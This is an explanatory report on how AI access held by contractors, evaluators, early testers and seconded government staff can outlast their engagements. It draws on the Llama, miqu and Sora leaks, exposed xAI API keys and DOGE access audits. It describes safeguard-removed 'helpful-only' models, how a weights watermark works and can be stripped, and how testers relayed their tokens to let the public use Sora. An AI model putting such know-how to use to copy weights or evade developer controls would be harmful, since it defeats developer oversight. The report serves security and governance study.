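# AI access held by departing contractors, seconded staff and outside evaluators

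## Who gets temporary access to AI systems, and what can outlast it

AI developers, and the companies and governments that use their systems, regularly give access to those systems to people they do not permanently employ. For example, a contractor rates a chatbot's answers for a few months, or a safety organisation tests a model in the week before its release. A temporary access holder is someone whose access to an AI system should stop when their engagement ends. Offboarding means the steps that end that access, such as closing accounts and collecting laptops, whether the person leaves or only changes role.

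Most of this is ordinary IT security that predates language models, but AI adds some complications. A trained model is a file, and anyone with a copy can run it without asking the developer. Developers also give testers versions of a model that they would not release to the public. And an AI agent (software that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself) can keep working after the person who started it has left.

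### Four groups of temporary access holders

Contractors who train, rate or test models are probably the largest group. Developers need them because improving a chatbot takes more human judgement than permanent staff can supply. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) described contractors who read real ChatGPT users' prompts and rate and criticise the answers. According to an internal OpenAI-related document that he obtained, a project can include more than ten thousand of them. Some work through a supplier, such as the AI-training company Mercor. If the developer runs the accounts and the supplier manages the people, the supplier has to report a departure before the developer can act on it.

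Seconded staff work for one organisation for a limited period while employed by another. A developer or one of its customers takes them on for expertise it lacks and needs only temporarily. *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, a January 2026 release from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a similar arrangement in which AI specialists join government for a year to build tools for transport, public safety and national security, with $1 million from Meta. The scheme is a fellowship rather than a formal secondment, but a host has much the same task of ending access when the year is up.

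Early testers try a model or product before its general release. Developers want them because outsiders find faults and uses that its builders did not think of. For example, OpenAI's Red-Teaming Network brings in external researchers to support the company's own testing (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*). Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave so that its makers can fix it.

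Outside evaluators are independent of the developer and test its models or examine its safety practices. Developers need them because the public has little reason to trust a company's assessment of itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) supports this point with the record of self-assessment in other industries. Developers also need them because some safety information would help attackers or competitors if it were published. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic gave this reason for offering evaluators deep access in return for reasoned conclusions that they can make public. The best-known evaluator is METR, a nonprofit. Its *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and free use of models, and states that METR takes no payment for the work.

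These groups overlap. A red-teamer may be a contractor, and an evaluator may work in the developer's office for months. After their work ends, what these people hold matters more than their titles.

### Forms of access, from shallow to deep

The most limited form of access is a chat account, which offers much the same interface that the public uses, sometimes with an unreleased model. An API key gives broader access. It is a secret string that lets software send requests to a model, and it works for anyone who has it. Its owner can use one key to send thousands of automated requests and can paste it into any number of programs.

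Evaluators often ask for a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not gone through the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They need it because when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, they can't tell whether it could have helped. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use such a version for a real attack.

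Access to model internals lets a tester see values such as activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes on its way to an answer), log-probabilities (how likely the model rates each possible next piece of text) and gradients (how the result would change if the model's parameters changed slightly). Downloadable weights give more access still. Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it, alter it and pass it on.

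Employee-like access is also among the deepest forms of access, but it covers the company as well as the model. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and that model architecture is among the few things withheld from them.

Researchers usually sort access with three terms from software testing. Casper and colleagues define them as follows:

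- Black-box access lets a user send inputs to a system and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, for example some activations or log-probabilities.
- White-box access is full access, including the weights, activations and gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further.

"Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, including source code, documentation, training data and internal test findings. Evaluators who work in the office gain mostly this kind of access.

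Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count a helpful-only model as black-box access, since the tester still sees only inputs and outputs, but Brundage and colleagues do not. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning on one's own data as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses grey-box to mean the logs, prompts and agent records that a business holds when it runs another company's model. So knowing that an evaluator had grey-box access gives only a rough idea of what that evaluator could have taken away.

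The useful distinction for judging what outlasts an engagement is whether the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of access levels, only full white-box access lets a tester copy the weights. They also describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run almost any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the same category.

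People who are never given a model's weights can still learn a little about its internals. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, and Charnock and colleagues cite research in which people with access to activations or gradients recovered some of the parameters. Casper and colleagues write that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop reconstruction, because a small subset of the weights reveals little, while certain products of weights and activations may reveal a lot.

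By the start of 2026, most outside evaluators had never held model weights that they could keep after their access ended. Brundage and colleagues found that third-party access was often limited to black-box queries, though a few pilots also included chains of thought, helpful-only versions and some private documents. Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

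| Form of access | What the holder can do | Usual term | What may remain after the developer cancels the credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat account | Type prompts, read answers | Black-box | Saved conversations |
| API key | Send automated requests from any program | Black-box | Saved outputs; programs that still run on some other key |
| Model with safeguards removed | Obtain answers that the public version refuses | Black-box or outside-the-box | Harmful outputs; methods for getting them |
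| Model internals through an interface | Record activations or log-probabilities, sometimes fine-tune | Grey-box or de facto white-box | Recordings that may permit partial reconstruction |
| Downloadable weights | Run, change and copy the model | White-box | The whole model |
| Employee-like access | Use internal tools, read documents, talk to staff | Largely outside-the-box | Copied documents; knowledge of plans and weaknesses |

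### What revocation can reach

Revocation means making an account, key, session or permission stop working. It deals fully with one kind of remnant, the working credential, provided that somebody finds every credential. This tends to be difficult because one person may collect a chat login, two or three API keys, a browser session that stays open and membership of a shared folder. Residual access is access that still works after the engagement that justified it has ended. The exposure window runs from the end of the engagement until the last credential issued for it stops working, so closing the main account on the final day does not shorten the window if a forgotten key keeps working for another month.

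Whether a running program or agent outlasts a departed person's access depends on how it is set up. If it calls the model with that person's key, it stops working when the key is revoked. If it runs on the host's own servers under a separate account, it keeps running after the person's login is cancelled, and an administrator has to know it exists to shut it down. If it runs on downloaded weights on a private computer, the developer cannot shut it down.

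A developer can ask a former tester to delete transcripts, documents or weights, and can require it by contract, but it generally can't check whether the tester has done so. It also can't remove what the tester remembers. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who reviews several AI companies may unintentionally carry tacit knowledge (know-how that nobody has written down) from one to another. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies constantly recruit from one another. That comparison seems right, but they made it when evaluators rarely saw more than outputs, and an evaluator who works on site with a company laptop learns much more.

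Remedies for the knowledge people keep after their access ends therefore restrict the people rather than their accounts. The most common is a non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods, which bar a person from certain jobs for a time after an engagement. These would apply to moves between industry and auditing in either direction.

### Three situations

Three things can go wrong with an outsider's access, and each calls for a different remedy. News reports often call any of them a "leak" or a "breach".

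*Misuse while access is valid* covers any rule-breaking during the engagement. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst of the available answers to sabotage the models' training. Prompt offboarding would not have prevented this, but monitoring or narrower permissions might have.

*Residual access after the end* covers credentials that still work when they should not, even if nobody uses them. If a former worker does use an open account to cause harm, the case still belongs here, because closing the account on time would have prevented it. It is not always clear when access should end. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should keep access to a model version after newer ones replace it, so that they or others can repeat the tests. Access that a developer deliberately keeps open for this purpose is not residual, but access left open because nobody thought about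 it is.

*Leakage of copies or knowledge* covers whatever leaves the developer's control and stays useful without a credential. Unlike the other categories, leakage cannot be undone. The copying usually happens while access is valid, so a case can be both misuse and leakage.

An invented example shows how one person can be involved in all three. A developer hires a tester for six weeks to look for ways around a new model's safeguards, and gives her a chat account and an API key for a helpful-only version. In week three she lends the key to a friend, who uses the unguarded model for his own project, which is misuse while access is valid. At the end of week six the developer closes her chat account but has no record of the key, so a script on a server she rents keeps sending requests with it. This residual access has an exposure window of 19 days, ending when an administrator notices the bill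 and deletes the key. The script fails within seconds, but deleting the key does nothing about leakage, because the tester still has a folder of transcripts on her laptop in which the safeguards failed, and she remembers which tricks worked best.

If the developer had set the key to expire on the last day of the contract, that would have eliminated the 19 days but not the friend's project or the folder.

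### Why public cases cannot give a rate

Organisations rarely publish their offboarding failures, and they have little reason to. If an access key still works three weeks after its holder leaves but no harm results, the lapse is embarrassing, and an administrator can fix it in a minute.

The arrangements are mostly private too. Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluations nearly always rest on confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that regulators and the public seldom see the access terms. They also report that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party testing without naming the testers. The contractors who spoke to Cox did so anonymously because they were not allowed to talk to the press. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes workers it catches using AI for their tasks, but this policy does not establish how long each removed worker's last login kept working.

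According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, an outside investigator who arrives after an incident typically sees only inputs, outputs and other visible behaviour, and needs the cooperation of the company that holds the model for anything deeper. The investigator would also need that cooperation to get login records, which would settle whether a former worker's account was still open.

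Public cases are therefore a small and skewed sample. A model that somebody posts on the internet makes news within hours, while an unused account that nobody closed leaves no trace outside the company, so published incidents probably overstate leakage relative to residual access. No one publishes the number of engagements that end each year, either. If one departing worker in a thousand kept a working credential, a project of ten thousand people would leave behind ten working credentials, and no one could use the public record to tell that rate from one ten times higher or lower.

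## Early testers who passed on what they were given: Llama, a Mistral model and Sora

Three leaks between March 2023 and November 2024 involved early access to a model: Meta's Llama, a Mistral model known as "miqu", and OpenAI's video generator Sora. As far as anyone has established, the people responsible passed on what they had while their access, or their employer's, was still valid, so faster offboarding would not have prevented the leaks. The cases differ mainly in what the developer could do afterwards. OpenAI ended the Sora leak within hours, while Meta and Mistral could not get their models back.

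### Llama, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA (later spelled Llama) on 24 February 2023. The language model came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access case by case, for noncommercial research only, to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Meta argued that restricted access had kept researchers from understanding how such models work and from reducing their bias and false statements. It therefore gave approved applicants the weights themselves, while most rival companies offered only an account on their own servers.

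Meta seems to have screened applicants lightly. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, applicants gave Meta an email address and, once vetted, could download the files. It is unclear how many people Meta approved. *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama* (Meta, 2023) reports more than 100,000 requests for access by July, but many may have come after the leak.

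The number of recipients matters because a single leak is enough. If each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, sharing them with 100 people carries about a 10% chance of a leak, and sharing them with 1,000 carries about a 63% chance.

Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* made each licence personal and non-transferable, and let Meta end it at any time by giving notice. Licensees could distribute copies for their own noncommercial research if they attached the licence, though Meta can hardly have meant this to cover a public download. The agreement didn't require licensees to delete or return the files when the licence ended. Such a requirement probably wouldn't have stopped the leaker, but without one, even honest researchers had no explicit instruction to delete the model.

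On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the model on the message board 4chan as a torrent, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. People who download a torrent also share pieces of it with one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin. The engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched.

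Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, then made the model much easier to get. He noticed that the leaker had accidentally left a working personal download link from Meta in the torrent. He publicised it, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the weights to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads, and pointed his download script there instead. According to his notes published with the script, the full set was 219 gigabytes and took under two hours to download, compared with about six by torrent.

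Meta could close the link because it led to Meta's own server, but the company had no control over the copies that people had already made, so it turned to copyright law. On Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, a staff member posting as osanseviero told users in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had asked for a page there to be removed. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that the site's chief executive also warned users against uploading the weights.

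The best-documented request is the notice that Meta (2023) sent to the code-sharing site GitHub on 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared. It named only Presser's repository, but GitHub applied it to the whole network of 403 repositories, which consisted of the original and other users' copies. Presser's repository offered a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere, so the takedown removed a convenient way to get them but did not affect the torrent. Meta's requests probably discouraged reputable companies from hosting the model, which would have made it harder for casual users to find, but anyone determined to get it still could.

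In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to circumvent the approval process, but defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the same outlet that the model was in "the worst place of all", because it was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research lab EleutherAI, was more worried about trust, telling The Verge that leaks like this make companies less willing to share models with researchers at all.

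In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them (Hawley, 2023). They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API, or in a restricted environment that Meta controlled, instead of giving each of them a copy of the model to keep. The senators accepted that having the full model allows research that closed systems don't readily permit.

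Six weeks later Meta publicly released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. By then the company had evidently decided that it did not need to control who held its models. The Llama case therefore shows little about how much harm such a leak can do, though it is still good evidence of how quickly restricted weights can spread.

### Mistral's "miqu", January 2024

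Another leak involved a model that Mistral, a French AI company, had built from Llama 2 for a few early customers. In January 2024 a copy appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan under the name miqu-1-70B, and users guessed that Mistral might have planted it as publicity.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, instead blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat. He said the model was an old one that Mistral had "distributed quite openly", so the company does not seem to have guarded it closely. Still, The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had openly released at the time, in most of the tests users ran.

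Meta had approved its recipients individually, whereas Mistral had given its model to a company, which decided which of its staff, including the leaker, could reach the files. A developer in that position depends on its customer's controls. It may not know who has access, let alone when one of them leaves.

The public response was cheerful. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the leaked model's page, users urged Mensch directly to publish a more precise version. One told him the people using the model would be among his best ambassadors. Another asked for the name of the "ex-employee", though Mensch had not said in his statement whether the person had lost their job.

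### What a watermark in the weights can do

Mensch described the leaked copy as "quantised (and watermarked)". Quantising a model means rounding its weights to shorter numbers, which makes the file smaller and lets the model run on cheaper hardware. A watermark here is a hidden pattern in the weights that the developer can later recognise. Mensch did not explain how Mistral's watermark worked.

A developer could secretly pick 1,000 of a model's billions of weights and nudge each one very slightly up or down in every customer's copy, using a different random pattern for each customer. The changes would be too small to affect the model's answers noticeably. If a copy leaked, the developer would subtract the original weights from the leaked ones and compare the differences with its list of patterns. An unrelated customer's pattern should match in roughly 500 places by chance, give or take about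 16. Even if rounding had reversed 300 of the nudges, the right customer's pattern would still match in 700 places, far too many for a coincidence.

This method has several limits:

- It identifies a copy, not a person. If forty employees of a customer could open the file, the developer needs that customer's own access records to get any further.
- It works only if each recipient got a different pattern. One pattern shared by all customers would prove that the model was Mistral's without showing who had leaked it.
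- People can damage the pattern by training the model further or adding noise to the weights. Two customers who compare their copies can also find places where the nudges differ.
- Nothing about it stops the leaked model from running.

A watermark can still discourage leaks if recipients know about it and expect the developer to act. The employee at Mistral's customer either did not know about the watermark or leaked the model anyway.

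The miqu leak also provides little evidence about how robust Mistral's watermark was. If the employee quantised the model before posting it, the watermark survived quantisation. But one user on Hugging Face guessed that the leaker had only had the quantised file. In that case, Mistral might have added the watermark after quantising the model, or checked beforehand that it survived.

Meta had a cruder way of tracing Llama. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the leaked files, and Presser expected that Meta could match the personal download link to its recipient. A more careful leaker could easily have deleted the identifier, because it sat beside the weights and not inside them. Di Ferrante's finding that the leaked files matched the official ones suggests that Meta had not put a different watermark in each researcher's copy, though this depends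 on how exact his comparison was. Several days after the leak, Analytics India Magazine saw no sign that Meta had acted against the leaker.

### Sora, November 2024

OpenAI first showed Sora, which turns written descriptions into short videos, in February 2024. It kept the model on its own servers and gave early access to a group of artists, designers and filmmakers. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that some of these testers opened the tool to the public on 26 November in protest.

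The Sora testers had no model file to publish, so they used their authentication tokens instead, according to TechCrunch. Like an API key, such a token is a string that proves to a server that a request comes from an approved user. The group built a web page on Hugging Face where anyone could type a description. The page forwarded it to OpenAI with a tester's token attached, and OpenAI's servers made a video of up to ten seconds. To OpenAI's systems, visitors' requests would have appeared to come from the artists.

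The page had stopped working by 12:01 p.m. Eastern time. SiliconANGLE's *Artists briefly leak access to OpenAI’s Sora video generator* (2024) and the artists both said that OpenAI blocked access after about three hours. OpenAI apparently blocked every early user, not just the tokens behind the page, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), so artists who had taken no part in the protest lost access too. It probably did this because closing the whole programme was quicker than working out which tokens the group had used, and also prevented another tester from repeating the protest.

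Visitors had saved or posted a number of short videos, and these remained outside OpenAI's control. Most carried OpenAI's visible watermark, which shows viewers that a video came from Sora. Unlike a watermark in a model's weights, it isn't designed to reveal who leaked something.

The artists complained about labour and publicity in an open letter, quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024). They wrote that OpenAI had promised them a role as early testers, red-teamers and creative partners, but they believed it was using them for "art washing", meaning to persuade the public that Sora was good for artists. They wrote that they were not OpenAI's free bug testers or "PR puppets". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024) counted more than 600 signatures, but it is unclear how many signatories had test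 access.

Two of the artists' objections concerned the terms of access. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI had to approve any Sora video before a tester could share it widely, and only selected artists would get to screen their work. The artists thought this was poor compensation from a company worth $150 billion. ForkLog quoted them as writing that they objected only to how OpenAI had run the programme and was shaping the tool, not to the use of AI in art.

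OpenAI rejected the accusations. It told The Decoder that taking part was voluntary, that testers had no obligation to give feedback or even use Sora, and that hundreds of artists had helped it decide on features and safeguards. The testers' only duties were to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details.

OpenAI's reply is fair in that nobody had to join, but it does not address the approval rule. If a company chooses which results the public sees, its testers' published work will look like an endorsement whatever they think, and a tester who finds the tool disappointing has no easy way to show it. The artists had a reasonable grievance about that. They could have published the letter without sharing the tool, though it would probably have got much less attention. Sharing their tokens was still misuse of valid access, and OpenAI could have reduced the risk with fairer terms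 as well as tighter security.

### Why hosted access is easier to take back

When a developer hosts a model, every request goes through its servers, so it can cut off everyone using a token within minutes by cancelling it. The three hours in the Sora case and the two hours in which Presser's followers used Meta's link were mostly spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The developer cannot cut off people who have downloaded the weights, because they can run the model without its servers.

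Meta wanted researchers to be free to examine and alter its model, and hosting a model takes away some of that freedom. Developers of closed models have mostly accepted this loss, and Brundage and colleagues found in 2026 that even outside evaluators often get only black-box access. De facto white-box access would restore some of the lost research value, and is close to what the senators suggested to Meta.

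However, hosting a model does not guarantee a quick response to a leak. OpenAI had little need to search for the Sora leak because the testers announced it in an open letter on a popular website. A developer is much less likely to notice a tester quietly lending a token to a few friends. Hosted models remain exposed to that kind of sharing, as Anthropic found when outsiders used a contractor's access to its Claude Mythos Preview model.

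## Exposed xAI keys and staff on temporary government assignment

In spring 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accidentally leaked an API key that kept working for at least 59 days after the employee was warned. In July a US government worker, Marko Elez, accidentally published another xAI key. Elez had worked at several federal agencies that year, sometimes on loan from one to another, so his case also raises the question of who closes a borrowed worker's accounts.

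### The first xAI key

The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on 1 May that a member of xAI's technical staff had left the key in code on GitHub. This person was an employee, not a temporary access holder, and there is no sign that they had left the company or meant to share the key. A key forgotten by a temporary access holder would work the same way.

GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed passwords and keys, found that this key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. They included unreleased versions of the chatbot Grok, such as "grok-2.5V", and models with names like "tweet-rejector" that suggest internal use. Another was called "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier thought xAI had trained some of the models on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

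GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, so GitGuardian wrote to xAI's security team. xAI told GitGuardian to use its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. The code disappeared from GitHub a few hours later, 59 days after the first warning. KrebsOnSecurity did not report when xAI revoked the key, so it may have kept working after the code was gone.

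GitGuardian complained that xAI's website had no security.txt file, the standard place for a company to list its security contact. The missing file seems to have caused a delay of hours rather than weeks, because GitGuardian did not approach the security team directly until 30 April. The longer delay came about because GitGuardian sent its first warning only to the employee, who either missed it or did not act on it. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys, who first publicised the leak, blamed weak key management and too little monitoring inside xAI.

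It is unclear whether any outsider used the key. GitGuardian warned that careful questioning of the private models could have revealed the companies' intellectual property, but Caturegli saw no indication that the key exposed government or user data. Requests made with the key carried the employee's identity, so xAI could not have detected an outsider from the account name alone.

### The key that Marko Elez published

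On 13 July 2025 Elez uploaded a script, "agent.py", to GitHub with an xAI key inside it. A second article by KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that this key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest created four days earlier. The article did not give the number that were unreleased, so it is hard to tell whether this leak was as serious as the first.

Caturegli emailed Elez, and the code came down shortly afterwards. But according to Caturegli, the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its article on 14 July. There is no public revocation date for this key either, so it may have worked for only hours after the code came down.

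Elez worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in January 2025 to modernise federal technology and cut spending. Accounts of his employment status differ. KrebsOnSecurity called him a DOGE employee. Geek News Central (2025) relayed a TechCrunch report describing him as a special government employee, a category for people who perform temporary duties on no more than 130 days in a year. A March court filing listed him as a Labor Department employee on loan to DOGE, and as either on loan to or employed by four other agencies, according to WBHM's *DOGE staffer who shared Treasury data now has more access*. His status may have changed between March and July.

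It is also unclear how Elez got the key. He had worked for several of Musk's companies before joining the government, and if one of them gave him the key for his old job and forgot to revoke it, this was residual access. If he got it for his government work or as an ordinary customer, he was careless with access he was entitled to have. Either way, the key gave access to xAI's models, not to the federal databases he could reach through his job.

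KrebsOnSecurity's May article describes the person behind the first leak as working at xAI, but its July article calls them "another DOGE employee". One person could have held both jobs, but the May article is probably more reliable because it gives more detail about the leaker's position at xAI and mentions no government role.

### Why a key outlives the removal of a file

A developer's server generally accepts any request made with a valid key. Deleting an exposed key from GitHub does not invalidate it, so anyone who copied the key beforehand can keep using it until the developer or the account's owner revokes it.

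A key also works without a login, so it may keep working after its owner changes their password or returns their laptop, and on some services even after the owner's account is closed. Many keys have no expiry date, although developers can set one. A former user may forget the password to an abandoned chat account, but a script with a stored key can use it every time the script runs, without anyone having to remember it.

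People also have practical reasons to leave old keys active. A specialist on temporary assignment who builds a tool for an agency may put their own key into it, because that is the quickest way to get it running. Revoking the key when the assignment ends would then break the tool. Administrators may put off revoking it because they know this, or because they don't know which programs use the key and are afraid of breaking one.

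### Home employers, hosts and the accounts between them

A seconded person has a home employer, which usually continues to employ them, and a host, which directs their daily work. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies exchange staff with state and local governments, universities and some nonprofits, usually for an initial term of up to two years. The Act requires a written agreement, but it covers matters such as pay, benefits and legal status rather than computer accounts. British secondments usually rest on a similar agreement between the home employer and the host. Unless the agreement assigns responsibility for closing the person's accounts, the two organisations have to decide who will do it.

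The host should have the main responsibility for closing the accounts it has issued, because in practice only the host can close them, and it knows when the secondment is due to end. But if the person resigns from the home employer before then, the host may not find out unless that employer tells it.

A host may also give a seconded employee guest access to a folder or an AI tool through their email address at their home employer. That email account stays open after the secondment ends because the person still works there, so the guest access lasts until the host removes it.

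A "detail" is a loan of staff within the US federal government. Guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, as described in the Government Accountability Office's *DOGE* (2026), treats people on detail as employees of their home agency, which must make sure they receive ethics training. It can do this by confirming that the host agency trained them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, obtained records for 64 DOGE staff from nine agencies and could confirm ethics training for only 49. Officials told GAO that some of the 28 people on detail should have done the training at their home agencies. An agency that relies on its partner for offboarding could have the same gaps in its records.

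With DOGE, even the workers' employer was in dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Punching In* reported that Judge John Bates, who was hearing a union lawsuit over data access, complained in March 2025 that the government had not explained whom staff with two employers ultimately answered to. A year later he ruled that there was still a real dispute over whether the DOGE workers were employees of the agencies whose data they used, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* (2026). The lawsuit concerns privacy law, not account closure, but an agency that can't identify a worker's employer may not know who should report that the worker has left.

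### Treasury closed the accounts but skipped the exit interview

Two GAO audits published in April 2026 provide the best evidence on whether agencies closed DOGE accounts. One, *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), examined the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the part of the Treasury that makes most federal payments. The Treasury had hired two DOGE staff and assigned them to projects on the bureau's systems, so the Treasury was in effect their home employer and the bureau their host.

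GAO calls the DOGE worker with his own accounts "employee B". He was almost certainly Elez, since Fortune (2025) names Elez as the Treasury worker who was accidentally given the power to edit code for a brief period and then resigned that February. GAO found that the bureau removed employee B's access on 6 February 2025, the day he resigned, which was within the two business days its policy allowed.

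However, nobody held an exit interview with employee B or had him sign a statement of his continuing duties to protect data. Bureau officials thought this was the Treasury's job, and the Treasury agreed but did not do it. More than a year after he left, GAO recommended that the bureau create a process for sudden departures and apply it to him too. The bureau replied that its exit procedures did not apply to Treasury employees. GAO pointed out that the procedures made no such distinction, and that the Treasury might not be able to explain which of the bureau's information was sensitive.

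A similar confusion had occurred when employee B arrived. The bureau gave him access to payment systems before he had signed its security rules, because officials assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had already signed them. It also accidentally gave him the ability to change data in one payment system between 31 January and 1 February, although GAO found that he changed nothing.

On 30 January, before his accounts were closed, employee B emailed an unencrypted file to two DOGE staff at another agency, the General Services Administration. The file contained the names of more than 350 people and the payments they had received. The bureau's software mainly checked for personal data sent outside the federal government, so it did not stop the email. Officials discovered the email only when they examined his laptop after he left. They considered the disclosure low risk because the file had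 no addresses or Social Security numbers.

His colleague, "employee A", had no account. Bureau staff opened the systems and showed employee A the data they asked for. When employee A left in June, there was no login to revoke, but there was also no log of what they had seen. Supervised access of this kind leaves no record unless someone takes notes. The bureau could not give GAO a full list of the systems involved.

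Elez soon regained access to government systems. Fortune (2025) reported that he had been on loan to the Department of Health and Human Services since 5 March, and that he could use a national directory of newly hired workers and an accounting system for Medicare and Medicaid payments. He also had access to four sensitive systems at the Labor Department. Each agency issued its own access, and nobody has shown that he kept any of his Treasury access in the meantime. But if someone works for five agencies at once and then leaves the government, all five have to learn of the departure so they can revoke the access they issued.

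### Unused accounts at the labour board

The other audit, also titled *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), covered a more typical secondment. From 16 April to 25 July 2025, the General Services Administration lent two employees to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the law on unions and collective bargaining. Under the agreements, the NLRB's chairman supervised them, but the board did not have to reimburse their home agency for their pay.

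The board created accounts for both on 24 April. They never collected their laptops or activated the accounts, and GAO checked the sign-in logs and found no use. The board disabled the accounts shortly after the agreements expired, which was good practice because unused accounts are easy to forget.

One of the two employees had received permission to create accounts for other people in a personnel records system. Any accounts created this way stay open after the creator's own account is closed, so they have to be closed separately. This employee never signed in and so created no accounts.

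The board perhaps went further than it needed to in August, when it deleted the accounts it had set up for the two employees in individual systems. After that, GAO could no longer verify how much access they had been given. Disabling an account ends access just as effectively and preserves the evidence.

GAO's findings do not cover the more serious accusation against DOGE at the NLRB. A member of the board's IT staff told Congress that DOGE workers had arrived in March 2025, unlawfully entered its case management systems and made it possible for outsiders to steal data. GAO started its review on 16 April to avoid overlapping with an inspector general's investigation. The whistleblower's lawyers rightly told Nextgov/FCW that the audit therefore could not address their client's account (Government Executive, 2026).

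### Social Security's corrections to the court

At the Social Security Administration, a court order rather than a departure required the agency to cut off its DOGE team. The task was much the same, because the agency had to find all of the team's access and end it. In March 2025 it told the court that it had done so. In January 2026 government lawyers filed a correction, which Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, sent on to the appeals court. It gives this sequence for 2025:

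- On 20 March the court issued a temporary order restricting the team's access to personal data.
- On 24 March, at about 9:30 a.m., a team member made the last of several searches for personal data in a copy of the agency's main file of Social Security number holders.
- The agency ended the whole team's access to personal data at about noon that day, four days after the order.
- On 26 March it gave one member access to ten sets of database tables containing personal data. It revoked this on 2 April, and the member never used it to look up personal data.
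- On 9 April it gave a member a call-centre profile that could also reach personal data. It revoked this on 11 June, 63 days later, and did not know whether anyone had used it to view such data.

These are the government's own admissions rather than a judge's findings, but they are fairly strong evidence because the agency had little reason to invent mistakes that contradicted its earlier statements. They suggest that the agency could cut off a whole team's access quickly once it acted, but had trouble keeping it cut off. Its staff granted both new permissions after telling the workers about the court's restrictions.

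The list of the team's access that the agency gave the court on 12 March was also incomplete. The correction added several items, including a system of employee records, a workspace that six team members could use to share data, and a tool that could connect to other data sources. All of these had been cut off by noon on 24 March, but an administrator working only from the original list would have missed them.

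Between 7 and 17 March, team members shared agency data through Cloudflare, an outside internet company that the agency had not approved to store it. Their agreements with the agency forbade unauthorised disclosures and required them to follow its rules. The agency learned of this only during its later review, and could not determine what they had shared or whether it was still on Cloudflare's servers.

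By April 2026 the Social Security Administration no longer had a DOGE team. Its *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order* (2026) argued that the case was therefore moot and that the judge should withdraw an order allowing the plaintiffs to gather evidence. But disbanding a team doesn't prove that all of its credentials have stopped working, and the agency would have to check the accounts to confirm that.

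### An allegation of kept credentials

A more serious allegation concerns a software engineer who used to be on the Social Security team. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an anonymous complaint alleges that he told colleagues at his next employer that he had kept his agency computer and credentials, with almost unrestricted "God-level" access, and that he had Social Security data on a thumb drive. If all of this were true, the case would involve both residual access and leaked copies.

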